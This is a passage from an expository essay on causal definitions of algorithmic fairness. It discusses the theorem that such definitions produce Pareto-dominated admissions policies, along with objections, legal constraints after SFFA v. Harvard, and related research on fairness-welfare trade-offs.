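Researchers can instead calculate the range of answers that the data allow. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) describes a method for doing this with categorical data. The method finds causal graphs that fit the data and removes those that conflict with expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, it samples causal models consistent with the data and calculates the fairness measure under each one. The results form an interval for the measure.

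Rho and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. They found that changing race to African-American had a positive effect on the score through common causes of race and the score, such as birthplace. Changing age from young to old had a negative direct effect.

Bounds can show how unfair an existing policy might be, and sometimes they are enough to show that fairness requires a lottery. For example, suppose 60% of applicants in a₀ and 30% in a₁ score high, and race and test scores have no common causes. The chance that a high scorer from a₀ would also have scored high in a₁ could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, but only a lottery is counterfactually fair for any value in that range.

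With finer scores, the answer can depend on untestable assumptions, such as whether ρ is exactly 1. A college that wanted its policy to be counterfactually fair for every possible value of ρ would have to use a lottery.

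## Objections to the model and the lesson for formalizing values

Theorem 1 applies only to stakeholders who judge a policy by adding up a value for each admitted student and who all rank the applicants within a group in the same order. A defender of a causal fairness definition can reply that many people do not think this way.

### Who is missing from the class

Nilforoshan and colleagues count only the preferences of decision makers, not those of applicants. In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants and 500 places, replacing a lottery with admission for the top half raises the expected number of graduates from 250 to 375. But 500 applicants go from an even chance of a place to no chance, and most of them would presumably object. In welfare economics, a Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off, so this change does not qualify.

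Diabetes screening comes closer to meeting the economists' test, because giving one patient a blood test takes nothing away from another. Corbett-Davies and Goel analyze screening and admissions separately. They expect broad agreement about a good screening policy, whereas people have competing interests in admissions.

The model also leaves out decision makers who disagree about how to rank applicants within a group. In the simulated college, an applicant with preparation 0 has a 50% chance of a degree if admitted and 38% if rejected. At preparation 2, the chances are 88% and 82%. An official who wants the most graduates in the class would pick the better-prepared applicant, while one who wants admission to raise the chance of a degree the most would pick the other, who gains 12 percentage points rather than 6. If both officials have a say, the swap used in the proof no longer pleases everyone.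 Some other change might please both, but the theorem does not guarantee one.

Some preferences about the class as a whole don't undermine the argument, because the swap leaves the number of students from each group unchanged. Someone who wants the target group to make up exactly a third of the class, or who values the first thousand target-group students more than the next thousand, still gains from the swap if they also want more graduates. The swap also preserves any benefit students get from a racially diverse class, which Corbett-Davies and Goel gave in 2018 as a reason to see admissions as a choice about a group. The theorem is less useful to a college that wants a mix of students within each group, such as some engineers and some musicians. A musician is then worth more when the class has few musicians, so applicants have no fixed ranking.

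### Fairness for its own sake

Some people think that a college wrongs applicants if their race affects their chances, and would accept fewer graduates to avoid this. Adding up the value of admitted students leaves this concern out. Someone who thinks an equal chance for every applicant is worth more than 125 graduates will prefer the lottery to admitting the top half, and that preference is consistent. The theorem shows that fairness requires a sacrifice, which this person already accepts. It cannot refute their view, because it assumes that only the admitted students matter.

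Nilforoshan and colleagues answer as consequentialists, who judge a policy by its expected outcomes. They point out that enforcing these definitions can harm the groups the definitions were supposed to protect. This is a strong reply to anyone who adopted a definition to help those groups, but it has no force against someone whose reasons were purely procedural. Corbett-Davies and Goel leave some room for such reasons by including due process among the considerations for a pretrial risk tool, alongside public safety and the number of people in jail.

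The procedural defense is most plausible for counterfactual fairness. That definition is about how the college treats applicants with given features, so it is at least clear who has a complaint when the college violates it. A college can violate counterfactual equalized odds while holding every applicant to the same standard, and it is then hard to say which applicant it has wronged. However, counterfactual fairness is also the definition that can force the college to run a lottery.

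### Separate cutoffs after SFFA v. Harvard

In June 2023, a year after the paper appeared, the US Supreme Court ruled in *SFFA v. Harvard* that colleges may not explicitly consider race in admissions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that colleges may still consider what applicants say about how race affected their lives, and may seek economic or geographic diversity.

The efficient policies in the model generally use race, even for an administrator who cares only about degrees. Test scores are noisy and the target group is less prepared on average, so the same score predicts a lower chance of graduating for a target-group applicant. The policy that produces the most graduates therefore requires a higher score from that group, while stakeholders with a large enough λ want a lower one.

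A fixed bonus for race was unlawful at public universities before 2023. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan system that automatically gave underrepresented minority applicants 20 points on a 150-point scale. The λ in the model works much like those 20 points.

A policy is Pareto dominated only if a better one is available, so the ruling matters for the theorem's practical force. Suppose 100 applicants have low scores, 100 have middle scores and 100 have high scores. Their chances of graduating are 30%, 60% and 70%, whatever their race, and the target group makes up 50%, 40% and 10% of them. The college has 150 places and may not look at race:

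| Policy | Low scorers admitted | Middle scorers admitted | High scorers admitted | Graduates | Target-group students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Single cutoff | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Preference for middle scorers | 40 | 70 | 40 | 82 | 52 |

The ordinary race-blind policy, a single cutoff, does not dominate the lottery, because anyone with λ above 1 prefers the lottery. The policy in the last row dominates it, and such a policy exists unless the target group's share falls exactly linearly as the chance of graduating rises. But that policy favors middle scorers over high scorers, which few colleges would want to explain. Under the ruling, the lottery is still formally dominated, but the college may have no sensible alternative that everyone prefers.

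The ruling also affects the fairness definitions, because a US college could not use separate cutoffs for each race even where those cutoffs are counterfactually fair, as in the simulation without the product term. The Court's rule concerns the use of race itself, whereas counterfactual fairness is meant to undo the effect of race on the score.

The mathematics doesn't depend on what the groups are. If the target group is applicants from poor families or rural areas, this ruling doesn't bar separate cutoffs, and the original argument applies. It also applies in countries and fields where the law lets institutions take race into account.

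### Causal fairness research since 2022

Plečko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs*, measure how much accuracy a predictor loses when it has to ignore the effect of a protected attribute along a particular causal path. In their simplest example, the attribute affects the outcome both directly and through an intermediate variable. If every coefficient and noise variance is 1, the equations give these results:

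| Predictor | Mean squared error | Gap between the groups' average predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1 | 2 |
| Direct effect removed | 1.5 | 1 |
| Direct and indirect effects removed | 4 | 0 |

Each step reduces the gap by 1, but removing the direct effect adds only 0.5 to the error, while removing the indirect effect adds 2.5. A designer could use these increases in error to decide which paths are worth blocking. The increase for each path can depend on the order of blocking, so Plečko and Bareinboim also give a method that averages over the possible orders.

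A later paper cites "Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences" (2022) as one of the few earlier studies of the tension between causal fairness and utility, and does not dispute it. The later paper summarizes the 2022 result as showing that there is almost always an alternative to the causally fair policy with higher utility and the same disparity between groups. Its own question is different: how much a single decision maker, with one measure of accuracy, loses by narrowing the gap between groups. It therefore does not answer the domination result.

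Two papers from 2026 build policies on counterfactual fairness, and neither cites Nilforoshan and colleagues. In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) want both decisions and their outcomes to be fair. They also use the term "Pareto", but apply it to two measures of unfairness rather than to stakeholders. They find the policies that cannot improve on one measure without getting worse on the other, then choose the one with the best results.

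One of their datasets, which resembles the admissions problem, covers 335 students who applied to an entrepreneurship program, of whom a policy may admit at most 179. The outcome is whether a student then works at a startup. The best policy without fairness requirements has an estimated success rate of 0.23. Their policy has a rate of 0.22 and reduces their measure of counterfactual unfairness in decisions from 0.69 to 0.09. A competing method reduces this measure to zero, but its success rate is only 0.16. Near-fairness lowered the success rate much less than exact fairness did, which is some support for rules that tolerate a small gap. Diversity has no separate value in the study, so we cannot tell from it whether stakeholders with different values would agree on a better policy.

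*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated decisions. It uses data on 207 patients in a program to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, the program chose between automated calls and a call from a counselor. Under the paper's method, 10% of decisions would have changed if the patient's ethnicity had been different, down from 46%, and the outcome score did not visibly fall. However, these data could hardly have revealed a loss, because the unconstrained policy scored 57.3, choosing at random scored 56.9, and results varied by about 0.7 between runs. In simulations, fairer methods generally had worse outcomes. Zhang and colleagues leave limits on resources, such as a fixed number of counselor calls, to future work.

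Neither method produces a lottery, because both assume that a person's features in one group determine what they would have been in the other. For counterfactual fairness, Bian and colleagues assume that changing group shifts a feature by the same amount for everyone, the exception Nilforoshan and colleagues gave to their lottery theorem. Zhang and colleagues assume that people keep their percentile, so someone at the 75th percentile of one group would be at the 75th percentile of the other. A college that accepted this could admit the top half of each group and be counterfactually fair. Whether the policy is useful or a lottery therefore depends on an assumption that data may not be able to confirm, as Silva's example of two causal models showed.

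### Conflicts between definitions and conflicts with welfare

Earlier impossibility results showed that fairness definitions conflict. In 2017, Chouldechova and, separately, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when groups have different rates of the outcome, a risk score generally cannot both indicate the same chance of the outcome in every group and have equal error rates across groups.

A designer can respond to such a conflict by choosing one definition. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024) offers a way to choose between two of them. Statistical parity is demographic parity applied to predictions. Predictive parity requires the outcome to be independent of group among people with the same prediction. For each causal path from the protected attribute, the designer decides whether it counts as a business necessity, a legal term for something relevant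 enough to the job to justify a disparity. Along the necessary paths, the attribute must have the same effect on predictions as on the real outcome, and along the other paths it must have no effect on predictions. The result is statistical parity if no path is necessary and predictive parity if every path is.

Choosing a different fairness definition from Nilforoshan and colleagues' list won't remove the domination result, because the result applies to each definition separately. They describe their theorem as a conflict between formal fairness and social welfare.

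Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved a more general result about welfare in *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001). Suppose everyone is equally well off under two policies, but an assessor ranks one higher because it is fairer. Now suppose the less fair policy also gives everyone a little money, so that everyone is better off under it than under the fairer one. If the assessor's ranking responds smoothly to money, a small enough amount will not change the ranking, and the assessor will still favor the policy that leaves everyone worse off.

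Kaplow and Shavell need to show a conflict in only one case, whereas the conflict in Theorem 1 arises for almost every distribution of applicants. But their result covers any method of evaluating policies that gives weight to something besides welfare, and it counts the welfare of everyone affected, including any satisfaction people get from living under fair rules. Someone who values fairness independently of welfare can accept either theorem and keep their view.

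A related argument in philosophy is the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, then blinding everyone who can see would be an improvement in one respect, since it would make them equal to the blind. Most people find this absurd, though some egalitarians accept it and add that the change would be terrible overall. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell argue that many fairness methods level down in practice, by making the system perform worse for some or all groups. Demographic parity in diabetes screening is an example. In admissions the number of places is fixed, so a place that one applicant loses goes to another, and the loss is instead in the total number of graduates and in diversity.

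### Constraints and objectives

A constraint puts no limit on what an institution must give up to satisfy it. If equal error rates are mandatory, a college has to close a gap of a tenth of a percentage point even if a hundred fewer students graduate as a result. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that a 2019 Idaho bill, which never passed, would have required pretrial risk tools to have equal error rates across groups. When a value is part of the objective instead, its weight limits how much of the other goals can be given up for it, as λ does for diversity.

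Not every constraint leads to a dominated policy. If the college maximizes the number of graduates subject to a minimum number of target-group students, its policy is on the Pareto frontier, because the same policy also maximizes graduates plus λ times target-group students for some λ. The minimum applies to something the stakeholders want more of. But none of them values equal error rates for their own sake, and a gap in error rates counts as a violation whichever group it favors.

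Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell propose minimum rates for every group instead of equal rates. In the earlier example with two beta distributions, requiring the college to admit at least 45% of each group's would-be graduates would allow the efficient cutoffs of 0.707 and 0.5, which exact counterfactual equalized odds forbids.

Fairness can also guide the choice of policy without being a constraint or being traded against welfare at a set rate. In *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020), Viviano and Bradic's policymaker first finds the policies for which no alternative raises one group's welfare without lowering another's, then chooses the least unfair of them. This avoids Kaplow and Shavell's conclusion because fairness never outweighs even a small gain for everyone. Any legal fairness requirement limits the available policies from the start. Bian and colleagues reverse the order, putting fairness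 before results.

Nilforoshan and colleagues recommend putting preferences for diversity into the utility function and maximizing that function without a fairness constraint. This approach still requires causal reasoning, because the college has to predict what would happen to applicants if it admitted them.

*Learning to be Fair* (2021), by Alex Chohlas-Wood and colleagues including Goel, illustrates the approach with a government program that gives people rides to court. If one racial group lives farther from court, equal spending per group means fewer rides in total, and perhaps more people punished for missing court. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues first ask stakeholders how they would balance equal spending against court appearances. An algorithm then tries out decisions and learns from the data which policy best fits the answers. A preference for equal spending falls outside the class in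 Theorem 1 because it depends on group averages and is not a sum over individuals. A consequentialist can therefore give weight to some kinds of parity, as long as the weight is finite.

Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the effects of decisions and learning what people want are both hard in practice. A college has little evidence about how the kinds of applicants it has always rejected would have done. Stakeholders will also disagree about λ, and the theorem provides no way to choose among their values.

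The data may also be biased. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police often arrest Black and white people at different rates for the same minor offenses, so a model that predicts arrests can overstate Black defendants' risk. A policy that maximizes utility based on those predictions will treat Black defendants too harshly. Equalizing error rates does not reliably fix this, because the error rates are calculated from the same arrest records. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest instead predicting arrests for violent crime, since researchers believe those arrests are less prone to this bias.
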